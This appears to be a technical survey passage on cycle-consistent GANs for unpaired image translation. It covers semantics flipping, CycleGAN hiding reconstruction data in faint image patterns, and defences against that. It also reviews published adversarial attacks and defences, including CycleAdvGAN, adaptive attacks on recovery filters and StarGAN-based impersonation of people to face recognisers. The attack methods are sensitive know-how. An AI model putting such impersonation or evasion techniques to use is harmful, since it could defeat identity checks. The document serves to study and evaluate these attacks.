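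Their own suggested explanation is that the faithful translation is usually the simplest function whose outputs match the target collection. They measure a function's complexity by the smallest number of layers a network needs to compute it. Researchers tend to choose networks just large enough to learn the faithful translation. In a small example, Galanti and colleagues map one line segment onto another. Infinitely many maps preserve the even spread of points, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two of them, the direct map and its mirror image. On this account, a network with just enough layers to darken a photograph may have too few to redraw the animal as well.

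Under the hypothesis, a small network can learn a faithful translation from the GAN loss alone, but a network with too many layers may not. This is only a tendency, since the mirrored line segment is as simple as the direct one. Simplicity also depends on the network. Moriakov and colleagues used a generator that passed each digit through a narrow layer with no connections around it, so it could not easily copy the image. They also suspect that the architecture strongly influences which solution a CycleGAN finds.

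### Collections with different proportions

So far the swap has only been as good as the faithful translation. It becomes better when the two collections contain different proportions of cats and dogs. Suppose 70% of the day pictures show cats, but only 30% of the night pictures do. The faithful $G$ then produces night pictures of which 70% show cats, and $D_Y$ can use the excess of cats to recognise translated pictures. The best discriminator that relies only on the animal outputs 0.3 for a cat and 0.7 for a dog, which gives a GAN loss of

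$$2\,(0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.7 \ln 0.7) \approx -1.22$$

The swap turns the cats (70%) into dogs and the dogs (30%) into cats, which matches the proportions of the night collection. $D_Y$ can then do no better than output 0.5 for every image, and the adversarial loss falls to $2 \ln 0.5 \approx -1.39$. The same happens for $F$, and the cycle loss is zero with or without the swap. Since the generators minimise the adversarial loss, the objective now favours the swap.

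A partial swap can also match the proportions. For every 100 day pictures, $G$ could turn 40 cats into dogs and leave the other 60 animals unchanged. Matching the night collection requires at least 40 changes, because the number of cats has to fall from 70 to 30.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics*, describe this problem in real data and call the result semantics flipping. Images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V contain more sky and fewer trees than the Cityscapes photographs, so a generator that translates the game images into realistic photographs tends to paint trees into the sky. Most collections have such mismatches unless someone has carefully balanced them. Jia and colleagues also warn against scoring translations by how closely their distribution matches the target collection, as common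 measures such as FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) do. In the cats and dogs example, such a score would favour the swap.

Their remedy, SRUNIT, extends the earlier system CUT, which has no $F$ and no cycle loss. CUT learns features that match each output patch to the input patch at the same position. SRUNIT also adds small random changes to the generator's internal representation of the input, and penalises the generator if the features of the output then move away from those of the original. This is meant to ensure that two nearly identical patches of sky both remain sky. A generator that turns only some sky into trees has to treat similar patches very differently, which raises the penalty. Consistency alone would not stop a generator from turning every cat into a dog, so the idea is better suited to partial flips.

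Jia and colleagues tested SRUNIT on Cityscapes label maps and photographs selected to have different class proportions. A segmentation network recovered the correct class for 80.7% of pixels in SRUNIT's photographs, compared with 75.1% for CUT and 66.4% for CycleGAN. SRUNIT's lead over CycleGAN was much smaller on the game images (67.2% against 66.3%), and CycleGAN had better class overlap (0.238 against 0.227). SRUNIT therefore reduces flipping on some data but does not reliably outperform the cycle loss.

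### Information hidden in the translated image

The cycle loss can fail to penalize a partial flip, in which $G$ turns some cats into dogs. To reconstruct the original images, $F$ must distinguish the night dogs that used to be cats from the others, and there may be no visible clue. But $G$ can encode this information in the image in a form that people do not notice.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. In the notation used here, which swaps their $F$ and $G$, $G$ turns a photograph into a map and $F$ turns it back into a photograph. One test photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the map, yet the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstruction. Chu and colleagues saw details recovered this way with nearly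 every photograph they tried. When they increased the local contrast of a generated map, they saw a fine pattern, beyond anything in a real map, in areas that had looked uniform.

They then added random noise to the map and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3/256, about three brightness levels, did nearly as much damage as far stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, rapidly varying detail rather than in the roads and blocks a person would see on the map.

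The hidden code has some structure. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field at two positions and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees. When they added one of the changes to a map of another place, the tree did not always appear, and the image sometimes contained artefacts.

Many photographs correspond to the same map, because a map does not record details such as the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. A realistic map therefore cannot visibly contain everything $F$ needs to reconstruct the photograph exactly. CycleGAN hides the missing details in the map because the cycle loss penalises any reconstruction error.

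Chu and colleagues argue that this training amounts to an adversarial attack by one generator on the other. To attack $F$ directly, they chose a target photograph $x^*$ and searched for a map $y$ that $F$ would turn into it:

$$\min_{y} \|F(y) - x^*\|$$

Chu and colleagues used gradient descent to alter an unrelated map, as in an ordinary white-box attack. A change too faint to see was enough to make $F$ produce almost any photograph they chose. The first half of the cycle loss, $\|F(G(x)) - x\|$, has the same form as the objective of this attack, with $x$ as the target photograph and $G(x)$ as the map. Training $G$ to reduce this loss therefore trains it to make adversarial inputs for $F$. An ordinary attack leaves the attacked model fixed, but CycleGAN training also adjusts $F$ to reduce the same loss, so $F$ becomes easier to control. In line with this, Chu and colleagues found that the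 change needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank during training.

A small cycle error is therefore weak evidence that the visible content of an image has survived. Successful attacks are also harder to explain. If a classifier fails on a translated street scene, the cause could be the fog or a faint pattern that $G$ added and $F$ uses to reconstruct the original image. A tester can check this by compressing the image or adding slight noise and running the classifier again.

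### Two defences against hidden information

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, call this behaviour a self-adversarial attack. In one example, CycleGAN turned a game image into a label map that marked a car as part building and part tree, but then reconstructed the car perfectly. They found similar behaviour in two other translation systems, UNIT and a version of MUNIT with a cycle loss.

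Their first defence adds random noise $\Delta$ to the translated image before $F$ receives it:

$$\|F(G(x) + \Delta) - x\|_1$$

The noise is about as strong as the hidden signal and disrupts it, so the generators can't use the signal to lower the loss. The second defence, the guess loss, adds another discriminator. It receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and guesses which is the reconstruction, while the generators learn to make it guess wrong. Unlike an ordinary discriminator, it compares a real and a generated image of the same scene, which Bashkirova and colleagues expected to make traces of the hidden information easier to detect.

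They also measured how much information the generated label map hides. A real label map uses a small set of fixed colours, so they replaced every pixel of the generated map with the nearest permitted colour, which removes faint patterns, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They call this measure reconstruction honesty, although a lower number means less hidden information. For a second measure, noise sensitivity, they added increasing amounts of noise to the translated image and summed the changes in the reconstruction. In the table, accuracy is the average share of correct pixels per class when a model turns images into label maps or street maps.

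| Model | Game images: accuracy | Game images: honesty measure | Game images: noise sensitivity | Aerial photos: accuracy | Aerial photos: honesty measure | Aerial photos: noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 446.9 | 23.3% | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| With noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 94.2 | 24.2% | 12.3 | 222.2 |
| With guess loss | 23.7% | 11.4 | 212.6 | 24.1% | 7.5 | 235.4 |
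| pix2pix, trained on pairs | 40.4% | – | – | 30.1% | – | – |

On the game images, both defences cut the honesty measure by more than half, but accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. Hidden information was therefore not the main reason for the wrong labels. UNIT's results support this, since its honesty measure on these images was only 6.4 and its accuracy was 7.5%. Its reconstructions depended more on the visible map, but the map was usually wrong.

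The defences helped more when Bashkirova and colleagues translated pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another. Each input in this task has a single correct output, so hiding information should be unnecessary, but CycleGAN was still sensitive to noise. Its mean squared error fell from 32.5 to 22.2 with the noise defence and to 23.6 with the guess loss. Several of the defended models also gave the cycle loss a lower weight, which may explain some of the improvement in these experiments. For the game images, the weight was 10 in the original CycleGAN, 5 and 3 for the two directions with the noise defence, and 1.5 and 1 with the guess loss. However, Bashkirova and colleagues report that translations of those images became unreliable when they lowered the weight without adding a defence.

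Errors are also easier to see when less information is hidden. The guess-loss model's training data contained no green and white truck, and the model labelled the green part of one as vegetation and the white part as building. It then reconstructed the truck only roughly, whereas the original CycleGAN could perfectly reconstruct an object it had labelled wrongly.

Neither defence prevents a complete exchange of cats and dogs. $F$ can turn the visible dog in the night picture back into a cat, so the reconstruction doesn't depend on a hidden signal that noise could destroy.

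### How much extra information makes the translation unique

More recent work studies what extra information makes a translation identifiable, meaning that the true translation is the only perfect solution to the training problem. Newer kinds of generative model do not achieve this by themselves. In *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, Shrestha and Fu (2025) trained a flow-matching model, which moves an image gradually from one domain to the other, to turn portraits into cartoon faces. Without extra information, it often produced a cartoon of a different-looking person, as CycleGAN did.

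They solve this by dividing both collections into matching groups and requiring a single translation to match every group at once. In the cats and dogs example, day cats must become night cats and day dogs must become night dogs, which rules out the swap. Shrestha and Fu proved in 2024 that the translation is unique if the groups are diverse enough, meaning that for any two separate regions of the source domain, at least one group gives the two regions different probabilities. Swapping the regions would then change that group's distribution.

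Labels for cats and dogs would not satisfy this demanding condition. If cats facing left are as common as cats facing right, the two kinds have equal probability among cats and zero among dogs, so a translation could still exchange them. This may not matter to an attacker, because the label "cat" remains correct.

Shrestha and Fu's experiment used 5,000 portraits and 4,084 cartoon faces, grouped by gender. They used DreamSim, an automatic measure of visual difference, to compare each cartoon with its source. Lower scores are better. Their method scored 0.59, compared with 0.63 for CycleGAN and 0.66 for flow matching without groups. This is a modest improvement, since each method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06. An older GAN version of the same idea scored 0.58, though its training was unstable.

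Labelling every image is often expensive. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, proved that a single matched pair can be enough if the true translation is sparse, meaning that each part of the input affects only a small part of the output. They express this with the Jacobian $J_G(x)$, a table of how strongly each output value responds to each input value. For every input value, there must be a set of output values that have only that input in common. The method then looks for the invertible translation that solves

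$$\min_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\|J_G(x)\|_0 \quad \text{such that } G(x) \text{ matches } Y \text{ in distribution and } G(x_1) = y_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero and $(x_1, y_1)$ is the matched pair. The proof has three steps. Under a further technical condition, minimising the count leaves only translations that differ from the true one by reordering the input values and transforming each value separately. Matching the distribution reduces these to a finite number. A randomly chosen pair then excludes all the wrong ones with probability one.

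Sparsity, meaning that each output value depends on few input values, is a more precise version of the idea that faithful translations are simple. When a generator darkens a photograph, each output pixel depends mainly on the same input pixel, but when it redraws a cat as a dog, each one depends on many. The full Jacobian, which measures these dependencies, is too large to compute during training, so Shrestha and colleagues change a few randomly chosen input values at a time and penalise the resulting change in the output. They still use a cycle loss to make the translation invertible.

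One test was to rotate MNIST digits by 90 degrees. With one matched pair, the method had an average error of 0.20, compared with 0.60 for CycleGAN and 0.35 for Shrestha and Fu's earlier method, which used a label for every digit. Turning outlines into photographs of rotated shoes took ten pairs, because real images are only approximately sparse and training does not find the exact optimum. The perceptual difference from the correct photograph was 0.32 for the method, 0.65 for CycleGAN, and 0.29 for the earlier method, which used a shoe-type label for every image. Shrestha and colleagues rotated the shoes to make misaligned content more obvious. CycleGAN may do better when objects stay in the same place, as when a street scene is changed from day to night.

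The proof also assumes that the true translation turns the source collection into exactly the target collection. This assumption fails if cats make up 70% of the daytime images but 30% of the nighttime ones. A faithful translation doesn't change the proportion of cats, so the requirement to match the target distribution rules it out, however many pairs the attacker supplies. Matching the distributions separately for cats and dogs still works because the proportions no longer matter, but it requires a label for every image in both collections.

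## CycleAdvGAN: translating clean images into adversarial ones and back

CycleGAN accepts any two collections of images as its domains. In *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN*, Jiang, Qiao and colleagues (2019) used clean images as one domain and adversarial images as the other. One generator in their system, CycleAdvGAN, serves as an attack by turning clean images into adversarial ones. The other turns adversarial images back into clean ones, so it can serve as a defence by filtering each image before it reaches the classifier.

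### Training data and losses

Jiang and colleagues created the adversarial domain by attacking clean images with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially the many-step PGD attack. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, slightly less than 8/255. They trained each CycleAdvGAN on examples from only one method.

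Let $X$ be the clean images and $Y$ the adversarial ones, so that $G$ adds an attack and $F$ removes it. Each generator outputs a change that the system adds to the input, and $G(x)$ and $F(y)$ stand here for the finished images. The total loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_X) + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F) + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(G, F)$$

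The first three come from CycleGAN, with the FGSM or BIM examples as the target collection. The fourth term involves the attacked model $C$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(C(G(x)),\, t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[L(C(F(y)),\, k)\big]$$

Here $t$ is a wrong class and $k$ is the correct one. The first half falls when $C$ misclassifies the outputs of $G$, and the second when $C$ classifies the recovered images correctly. Computing the second half requires the correct class of every adversarial image, which is known only because each one was made from a labelled clean image. Jiang and colleagues do not report the weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$.

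### Accuracy, transfer and speed

The experiments used two small MNIST classifiers, one with dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and two larger CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table gives each classifier's accuracy. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack on adversarial images, or a weaker recovery on images translated back.

| Images | MNIST, LeNet-5 | MNIST, LeNet-5 with dropout | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 |
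|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.85% | 99.14% | 85% | 84% |
| FGSM | 6.12% | 10.53% | 10.27% | 13.2% |
| BIM | 0.76% | 1.1% | 8.96% | 8.97% |
| From $G$, trained on FGSM | 2.54% | 1.27% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| From $G$, trained on BIM | 0.6% | 0.43% | 1.98% | 2.6% |
| FGSM, after recovery by $F$ | 98.12% | 92.45% | 54.8% | 43.8% |
| BIM, after recovery by $F$ | 94.6% | 93.15% | 44.8% | 38.6% |

In every column, $G$ lowered accuracy more than the attack that supplied its training examples. Recovery worked well on MNIST but was much less complete on CIFAR-10, where $F$ restored about 60% of the accuracy ResNet-18 lost to FGSM and less than half of what it lost to BIM. A defender cannot know in advance which images an attacker has altered, so $F$ would have to process the clean ones too. Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurately the classifiers label clean images that $F$ has processed.

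The attacks also transferred between models. Jiang and colleagues made examples against the plain LeNet-5 and tested them on the version with dropout. Its accuracy fell to 46.5% with FGSM and 34% with the generator trained on FGSM, and to 28% with BIM and 24% with the generator trained on BIM. Between the two CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 32.6% with FGSM and 23.5% with its generator, and 19.7% with BIM and 13.6% with its generator. Each generator therefore transferred better than the attack it was trained on, but BIM itself transferred better than the generator trained on FGSM. Recovery brought accuracy back to 97% or more on MNIST but added only 10 to 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

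CycleAdvGAN generated 10,000 adversarial images in 0.52 seconds, compared with 1.73 seconds for FGSM and 18.4 seconds for BIM. Recovering clean images took 0.53 seconds. CycleAdvGAN's times exclude training and the FGSM or BIM run needed beforehand to create the adversarial domain.

### What the cycle loss contributes

Each adversarial image in CycleAdvGAN's training data has a known counterpart, the clean image that FGSM or BIM perturbed to make it, unlike the images in CycleGAN's usual tasks. The data count as unpaired only because the training ignores these pairs.

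Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) had already trained a recovery network, *APE-GAN*, on pairs of clean and adversarial images. It takes an FGSM example and learns to reduce the squared difference between its output and the clean original, along with a GAN loss. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, it lowered a classifier's error rate from 77.8% to 26.4%. On clean images, the error rate rose only from 9.9% to 10.3%. Jiang and colleagues did not use this classifier, so the two systems are hard to compare exactly. Still, APE-GAN recovered more of the lost accuracy from changes three times as large, and the CycleAdvGAN results give no evidence that ignoring the pairs helps.

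The perturbation budget also means the cycle loss is hardly needed to preserve labels. If $F$ just returned its input, the round trip would end at $G(x)$, which on CIFAR-10 differs from $x$ by at most 0.03 in any value, so the picture would still show the same thing. CycleAdvGAN's outputs are norm-bounded, so its success is not evidence that a cycle loss can preserve labels when an attacker changes the weather or a face in an image.

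A small cycle error doesn't guarantee a good recovery either. Kang, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *CAP-GAN*, point out that an adversarial image is very close to the clean one in pixel values, while the classifier's outputs for the two are far apart. A recovered image can be just as close to the clean one and still be misclassified. Their system also uses CycleGAN's losses between clean and adversarial images, but adds a loss that trains the recovery network to produce images that get the same response from the classifier as the clean ones.

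A simpler explanation for the strength of CycleAdvGAN's attacks is that $G$ trains directly against $C$ through $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, as AdvGAN's generator does. AdvGAN fooled undefended models almost every time without an adversarial domain or a cycle. Jiang and colleagues compare their system with FGSM and BIM but not with AdvGAN, and they never train it without the cycle loss, so their results cannot separate the effect of the cycle from that of the attack loss.

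They also argue that attack and defence improve each other. The abstract of the journal version, *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2020), describes attackers and defenders that "confront each other and improve their ability". The losses in the 2019 version do not make the two compete. The cycle loss trains $G$ and $F$ jointly to bring $F(G(x))$ back to $x$, so it rewards $G$ for attacks that $F$ can undo. $G$ could add a faint signal that makes its attacks easier to undo, as CycleGAN did with its street maps. No term rewards $G$ for an attack that still fools $C$ after $F$ has filtered it. In the transfer tables, the cells for recovery from $G$'s own attacks contain only asterisks, so it is unclear how well $F$ defends against $G$.

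### Attackers who know about the recovery network

The FGSM and BIM examples that $F$ repaired were made to fool $C$ alone. An adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence, would instead treat the filter and the classifier as a single network and look for a small change that fools the combination:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell\big(C(F(x'))\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is zero once the combined network gives the attacker's chosen answer, and $c$ balances the two terms. Jiang and colleagues did not try this attack, but Carlini and Wagner (2017) used it against APE-GAN in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They took an existing attack and changed it only by putting the recovery network inside the loss. It succeeded on every image in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average $L_2$ change needed rose from 2.04 without the defence to 2.17 with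 it on MNIST, and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the recovery network moved the adversarial images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. CycleAdvGAN's $F$ is the same general kind of network, and an attacker can compute gradients through it in the same way, so there is little reason to expect it to resist attacks better.

Keeping the weights of $F$ secret would probably not help much. MagNet, another defence in the same study, combines filters with detectors and picks a filter at random. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 filter networks of their own and made examples that fooled all of them. These examples then fooled the defender's networks at least 99% of the time.

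Kang and colleagues did run an adaptive attack on CAP-GAN. They report that it was more robust on CIFAR-10 than other defences that preprocess the image, in both white-box and black-box tests. They accept, however, that such defences are generally more vulnerable than adversarial training.

Later filters use diffusion models, and their initially reported accuracy has also fallen under better attacks. *DiffPure*, a well-known one, originally had 71.29% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. A later evaluation lowered this to 51.13%, and the attack in *ADBM* (2024) lowered it to 45.83%, partly by averaging over many of the filter's random runs. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples against one diffusion filter and tested them on other filters that used blurring, compression or diffusion. The examples succeeded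 80.4% of the time on average, within a budget of only 4/255. The attacker had no access to the other filters, but every system used the same classifier behind the filter, which makes transfer easier. They included APE-GAN in their survey of defences but did not test it.

### Cycle consistency in training a robust classifier

In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, Matyasko and Chau (2018) use a cycle loss in training the classifier itself, rather than adding a filter. They start from the idea that a robust classifier should make only mistakes that people would also make. To make it read a 1 as a 7, an attacker should have to draw the top stroke of a 7. Adversarial training assumes that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged, whereas Matyasko and Chau want a classifier that can be fooled only by changes that alter the correct label.

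The generator in their system is a fixed attack algorithm, $A(x, t)$, which alters an image $x$ until the classifier assigns class $t$ with a chosen confidence $q$. If $p_t(x)$ is the classifier's current probability for that class, each step adds

$$r = \frac{\log q - \log p_t(x)}{\|\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\|_2^2}\; \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

This is the smallest change that would reach confidence $q$ if $\log p_t$ were linear. Since it isn't, the algorithm repeats the step, up to five times in training. The target is the class with the nearest decision boundary, and $q$ is the classifier's average confidence on real images.

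A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish real members of a class from images that the attack has pushed into it. It has a separate output for each class. This matters because a critic that judged only whether an image looked natural would accept a barely altered 1, while a critic that asks whether it is a natural 7 will reject it. For an image with correct class $s$, the classifier $C$ then trains on

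$$L(C(x), s) + \lambda \log D_t(A(x,t)) + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\|A(A(x,t), s) - x\|_2$$

where $D_t$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that the image is adversarial. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second falls when the attack's output passes for a real member of class $t$. The third is the cycle loss: attacking the image towards $t$ and then back towards $s$ should return the original. The attack has no weights of its own, so the only way to lower the last two terms is to change the classifier. Training has to compute how each change to the classifier would alter the attack, which is expensive.

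The main test was on MNIST. Robustness in the table is the average $L_2$ norm of the change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, divided by the $L_2$ norm of the image. For the last column, Matyasko and Chau attacked 10,000 test images with their own algorithm and had Mechanical Turk workers label the results.

| Training of LeNet-5 | Error on clean images | Robustness | Workers chose the attacker's class |
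|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.64% | 0.148 | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training | 0.55% | 0.191 | 19.1% |
| Margin maximisation | 0.54% | 0.225 | 81.8% |
| Adversary critic | 0.93% | 0.278 | 92.3% |

Margin maximisation trains a classifier to keep its decision boundaries far from the training images. The adversary critic nearly doubled the change needed to fool an ordinary classifier, and people then agreed with most of the classifier's supposed mistakes, but the error rate on clean digits rose somewhat.

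The critic is not used after training, so a white-box attack on the classifier attacks the whole defence. That makes these results more informative than those for CycleAdvGAN's filter. However, Matyasko and Chau cut Carlini and Wagner's attack from 10,000 steps to 1,000, and a longer search might have found smaller changes that fool the classifier. Their adversarial-training baseline used FGSM, and they did not include the stronger PGD-trained network from Mądry's group. They state that the cycle loss improves robustness but report no run without it.

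### Detection by a cycle of labels

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) pursued the same aim and tested their defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Their classifier is a capsule network, which describes each possible class with a vector of features. A second network redraws the input from the predicted class's vector. The cycle loss trains the classifier to give the redrawn image the same class as the input. Unlike CycleGAN's cycle loss, which compares pixels, this one compares labels.

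At test time, the detector flags an input as adversarial if the two labels differ. If an attacker has invisibly altered a 4 so that the classifier labels it a 3, the redrawn image often still looks like a 4, and the classifier labels it a 4. Of two other detectors, one checks whether the redrawn image is close to the input, and the other checks whether the predicted class gives the closest match.

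Qin and colleagues wrote an attack that tries to fool the classifier while keeping the redrawn image close to the input and in the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and detectors that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, 28.9% of the attacks fooled the classifier and escaped detection. Two earlier detectors missed 97.8% and 98.4% of attacks designed for them. Qin and colleagues also trained a version without the cycle loss, and it detected fewer attacks. But they tested that version without the label check, which would have flagged a third of clean images, and used only the other two detectors. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the cycle loss from that of the extra detector.

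*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to judge whether such a result is believable. Suppose a detector accepts clean images and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within a distance $\varepsilon$. A classifier can then label an image that an attacker has moved by up to $\varepsilon/2$ by finding any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it that the detector accepts, and using that image's label. At least one such image exists, because the clean original is in range, and all of them lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the label is correct. The search is far too slow to use, but it shows that robust detection at 8/255 implies robust classification at 4/255. For 12 of 14 published detectors, Tramèr found that the implied classifier would be far more robust than any known.

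The same arithmetic gives Qin and colleagues' detector an implied accuracy of about 59% at 4/255, after subtracting 5% false alarms, 28.9% undetected attacks and 7.4% ordinary errors. The claim is plausible because the best classifier that Tramèr cites reached about 79%. It could still be too high, since Qin and colleagues tested only targeted attacks, and an attacker who accepts any wrong answer has an easier task. One of the two detectors that passed Tramèr's check also missed 97.8% of tailored attacks.

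Qin and colleagues then asked people to label the SVHN house numbers that had fooled the classifier and escaped detection, using attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. When the attacker used a substitute model, people saw the attacker's chosen digit in 69.7% of the images, compared with 14.3% for attacks on an ordinary network. Most of the substitute-model attacks had therefore changed the digit itself, so the classifier's answer was reasonable. On CIFAR-10, the undetected images did not reliably look like the attacker's chosen class.

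## Altered face images that fool face recognition

CycleAdvGAN's changes were too small to alter what a picture shows, so it had little need for a cycle loss to preserve the content. A generator that gives a face blond hair, glasses or make-up changes the image far more than the usual perturbation limits allow. In face recognition, the correct label is the person's identity, and the generator could easily alter the details that identify them along with the hair. Paired data are also scarce, because few people have two photographs of themselves that differ only in hair colour.

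### One generator for several attributes

In *Adversarial Image Translation*, Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019) trained a generator to make such changes and mislead a face recogniser at the same time. They started from *StarGAN*, a portrait translation system by Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017). StarGAN has a single generator $G(x, c)$, which takes an image $x$ and a label $c$ that lists the attributes the output should have. CycleGAN needs a separate generator for each direction between each pair of domains, so four domains would take twelve generators. The photographs, which are still unpaired, come from CelebA, which has 202,599 pictures of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "blond hair" and "eyeglasses".

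For each photograph with attributes $c$, training requests a random set of attributes $c'$. An auxiliary classifier $A$, like the one in AC-GAN, gives the generator a low loss if it finds the requested attributes in the output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log A(c' \mid G(x,c'))\big]$$

The generator then translates its own output back to the original attributes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - G(G(x,c'),c)\|_1\big]$$

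This is the cycle-consistency loss, with one network doing the work of both $G$ and $F$.

Kakizaki and Yoshida added an attack loss. It uses the attacked model's logits, the raw scores that it later converts into probabilities. Let $Z_i$ be the logit for person $i$, and $t$ the person the attacker wants to impersonate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(G(x,c')) - Z_t(G(x,c')),\; \kappa\big)\Big]$$

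The loss falls as the score of $t$ rises relative to the highest other score. With $\kappa = -0.3$, it stops falling once $t$ leads by 0.3, at which point the model considers $t$ only about 1.35 times as likely as the next candidate. The generator's full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

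where $\lambda$ is 0.2 for a recogniser that knows ten people and 0.5 for one that knows a hundred. The other weights are the same as in StarGAN. The GAN loss is the Wasserstein version, in which the discriminator outputs a score instead of a probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[D(G(x,c'))] - 10\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the line between a real and a generated image. The last term stabilises training by stopping the discriminator's score from changing too steeply. $D$ and $A$ together minimise $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ plus the classification loss on real photographs with their true attributes.

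None of these terms measures identity directly. A generator that always produced the target's face could do well on the discriminator, attribute classifier and attacked model terms. Only the reconstruction loss penalizes this, because $G$ could not recover different people from identical faces. But $G$ might still recover them if the images contained a faint hidden signal, as CycleGAN's street maps did, so people have to check whose faces the images show.

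### Success in fooling the recogniser

The attacked models were VGG16 and ResNet-50, two networks pretrained on faces. Kakizaki and Yoshida gave each a new final layer and trained it to tell apart 10 or 100 celebrities from 20 photographs of each. Every target needed a generator of its own, so they trained generators for all ten people in the smaller group and for five in the larger one. In the white-box setting, Kakizaki and Yoshida report these average success rates on photographs they had kept out of training:

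| Change to the face | VGG16, 10 people | VGG16, 100 people | ResNet-50, 10 people | ResNet-50, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 85% | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| Make-up | 83% | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Eyeglasses | 83% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

The average success rate for impersonation was about 92%, but some people were much harder to impersonate than others. With eyeglasses and the 100-person ResNet-50, the rate ranged from 50% to 97% across targets.

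Images made to fool one network fooled the other only 22% to 38% of the time. The attack loss may partly explain this, since it does not reward the generator for making the wrong class win by more than a small margin.

Success was higher when the attacker could query the black-box model. Kakizaki and Yoshida attacked a continually retrained copy of the model, as AdvGAN does, and success rose to 82–89% on the 100-person VGG16 and 69–73% on ResNet-50. The attack probably takes many queries, since training ran for 200,000 "epochs". If each was one batch of 32 images, the attacker had to submit 6.4 million generated faces, which the operator of a face recognition door lock would probably notice.

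To test whether the person was still recognisable, Kakizaki and Yoshida showed each of 100 pairs of original and altered images to five Mechanical Turk workers. In 76.6% of the answers, workers said that both pictures showed the same person. The two pictures in a pair share a pose and a background, which may have encouraged workers to say yes. But people also make mistakes when comparing two real photographs of one person, and the study did not include such pairs for comparison. If about a quarter of the altered images showed someone else, the true success rate would be closer to 70% than to 90%. This estimate is rough because it treats the share of answers as the share of images.

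### Errors without the attack loss

Kakizaki and Yoshida ran a useful control that many papers on such attacks lack. They trained StarGAN without the attack loss and measured how often the recognisers still identified the people in its output:

| Images | VGG16, 10 people | VGG16, 100 people | ResNet-50, 10 people | ResNet-50, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 97% | 95% | 100% | 96% |
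| Plain StarGAN output | 85% | 73% | 93% | 75% |

The researchers concluded that the models are robust to simple attribute changes. That is generous, since the error rate of the 100-person VGG16 rose from 5% to 27%. Some errors may come from the new hair or glasses, and others from flaws in the generated images or from changes that make the face look like a different person.

The control's 27% and the attack's 96% to 98% are not directly comparable, because the control figure includes every wrong answer, whereas the attack succeeds only if the model identifies the face as the chosen target. If the 27% were spread evenly over the 99 other people, the model would assign plain StarGAN images to any particular target about 0.3% of the time. For the ten-person VGG16, 15% spread over nine people gives 1.7%. The proper control is the share of plain StarGAN images that the model assigns to the target,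 which Kakizaki and Yoshida do not report. Unless the errors happened to be concentrated on the targets, the attack loss accounts for nearly all of the targeted success.

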